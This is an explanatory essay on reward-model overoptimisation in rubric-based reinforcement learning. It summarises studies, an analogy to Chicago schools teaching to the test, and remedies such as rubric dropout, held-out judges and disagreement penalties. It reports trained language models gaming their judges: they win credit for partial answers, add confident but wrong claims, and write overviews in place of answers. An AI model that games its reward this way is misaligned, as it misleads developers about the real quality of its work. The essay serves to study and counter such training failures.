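Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy pursues an imperfect score for too long. Human judgement was too expensive to consult constantly, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for it. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences and optimised policies against those. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they picked the best of many responses, the gold score followed

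gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the fall. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early.

Training with rubrics can produce the same curve, even though explicit criteria leave less to guess. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and every 20 steps had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the same answers to new questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21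 points from its peak. Greater strictness would explain lower scores throughout, but not a fall while the training judge's score rose.

One way to describe the problem is to split the judge's score into parts, as *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a reward model largely cancel out, as they do with human raters, but a bias towards, say, tidy bulleted summaries raises the score by the same amount every time one appears. If true quality is hard to improve and a summary is easy to add, training will favour adding the summary.

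**Faults in the judge.** *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes in applying a rubric from faults in the rubric itself. To measure the mistakes, it takes the criteria that a policy had newly satisfied according to its training judge and reports the share that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

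Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in about the same proportions. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. For example, if a criterion requires both the answer £50 and a reason for dividing by 0.8, a careless judge might give full credit for "£50" alone. That mistake would be harder to make if the criterion were split in two.

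**Faults in the rubric.** The panel then compared the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubrics, but the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they could not. On seven-point scales, the trained model was rated more complete than the original (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

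The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer contains, but not every way an answer might be false or tedious. The trained models wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. This evidence is correlational, and the judges who saw no rubric were also models with their own biases, but it is consistent with the checklist study. In that study, early models had begun to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself, and the researchers had to add an item to every checklist asking whether the answer addressed the request without irrelevant material.

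As a partial remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. They scored all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, which kept the scores comparable. The method is weaker when criteria are near-duplicates. If each of three versions of "well organised" has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight, so they also tried dropping similar criteria as a block.

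In the last third of training on science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge from 50.4% to 57.4%. In medicine the gain was only two points. The method slowed the decline but did not prevent it. All the science runs with the 8-billion-parameter model peaked near step 200. Stopping ordinary training there would have produced a better model (67.5%) than 600 steps with dropout (about 53%).

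A developer has to know when to stop training, though, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy absorbs the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. The gap measures only how well the policy follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair defective rubrics before training begins.

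### Teaching to the test

Schools have faced the same difficulty. In 1996–97, Chicago began using a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, to decide which pupils in three grades could move up and which schools to put on probation. Staff at failing schools could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) used individual pupils' records to compare scores after the policy began with the earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities.

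By 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the earlier trend, and reading scores were about 0.2 above it. Pupils' scores on a state exam with no such consequences showed no comparable jump. In mathematics, pupils gained about 7 percentage points on computation and number concepts, which the Iowa test emphasised, and 4.3 on problem-solving. In reading, they improved most on the questions at the end of the test, which suggests that some of the gain came from greater effort on the day. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often did not count. Science and social studies scores improved more slowly than scores in the tested subjects.

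Jacob's summary for general readers, *High Stakes in Chicago* in Education Next, is more cautious. The state exam put more weight on problem-solving, so scores on the two tests would not be expected to move together exactly, and pupils may have stopped trying on the one that no longer mattered. Scores on the state exam were rising before the policy and kept rising afterwards. Jacob also argues that a child who has learned to add fractions has gained something real, even if it doesn't show up on another test.

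The pupils in Chicago and the models trained by Mahmoud and colleagues both improved most at what the measure emphasised. The models then got worse by other measures, but the pupils apparently did not, probably because a teacher who drills computation still cares whether children can solve problems and can teach problem-solving in other lessons. In training, little besides the KL penalty protects a quality that the reward leaves out.

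As a safeguard, the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 federal law, required states to consider results from a separate national test along with their own. Developers can likewise keep a second judge, or a group of human raters, whose verdicts are never used in training. Those verdicts will stop being an independent check if developers start to optimise against them.

### Keeping the comments

In the example of responses A and B, a total of 0.75 could belong to either, depending on the weights. Developers who store only the total can't tell an accurate but unclear answer from a clear but less accurate one, and can't recalculate the total if they later change the weights. Storing the score for each criterion solves both problems and takes almost no extra storage. Storing the rater's comment as well shows why the accuracy score was low, and lets someone check whether a rising score reflects better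 answers or a trick that raises the score without improving them.

Written comments improve a policy only if they are used in training. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *More Than a Score*, used comments and scores together to train a system that recommends products. If a reader of fantasy novels gets one list of finance books and another of novels she has already read, both lists may receive the same low reward, though they need opposite corrections. To provide the missing detail, a model playing the customer writes a short review of each suggestion, and the policy uses the review to make a second suggestion. Both suggestions get a numerical reward, and the researchers then train the policy on both together, using GRPO. They report more accurate recommendations on three Amazon datasets.

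The comment here helps the policy find better suggestions, but the score still determines which ones it learns to repeat. The same is true of Song and colleagues' self-distillation method, which scores every revised answer. Comments can therefore supply much of the information about how to improve that a score leaves out, but they do not stop the policy from learning the wrong thing if the score rewards it.

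### What disagreement should do to the reward

A score can also hide the fact that raters disagreed, as *Let Me Teach You* points out about rankings. Suppose three of five raters prefer response A and two prefer B. If the developer records only the majority verdict, the reward model receives the same label as if all five had chosen A. Its loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and nothing in the data tells it to stop. If the developer keeps all five votes, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of choosing A is 60%, which means a gap of

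log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

So the simplest improvement is to keep every vote, but training can still exaggerate a small majority. In theory, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time, even though two in five raters preferred B.

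Whether that is a problem depends on why the raters disagreed. Developers should deal with mistakes and ambiguous requests before they affect the reward. If the raters simply prefer different styles, a developer could raise β, train separate reward models for different users, or leave style out of the reward.

Where a bad answer could do serious harm, it may be better to subtract something for disagreement:

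reward = average score − k × standard deviation

Suppose five raters all give one response 0.6, and give another 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Both responses average 0.6, but if the reward is the average minus half the standard deviation, the first keeps its 0.6 and the second falls to about 0.42. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) applied this kind of rule to several reward models trained on the same data, and it greatly reduced over-optimisation. However, disagreement between such models mostly reflects a lack of data, while disagreement between people may reflect real differences in what they want. The penalty is easy to defend for advice about drug doses, where two low scores may mean that two raters noticed a danger. For jokes or stories, it would train the policy to avoid anything that some readers love and others dislike.
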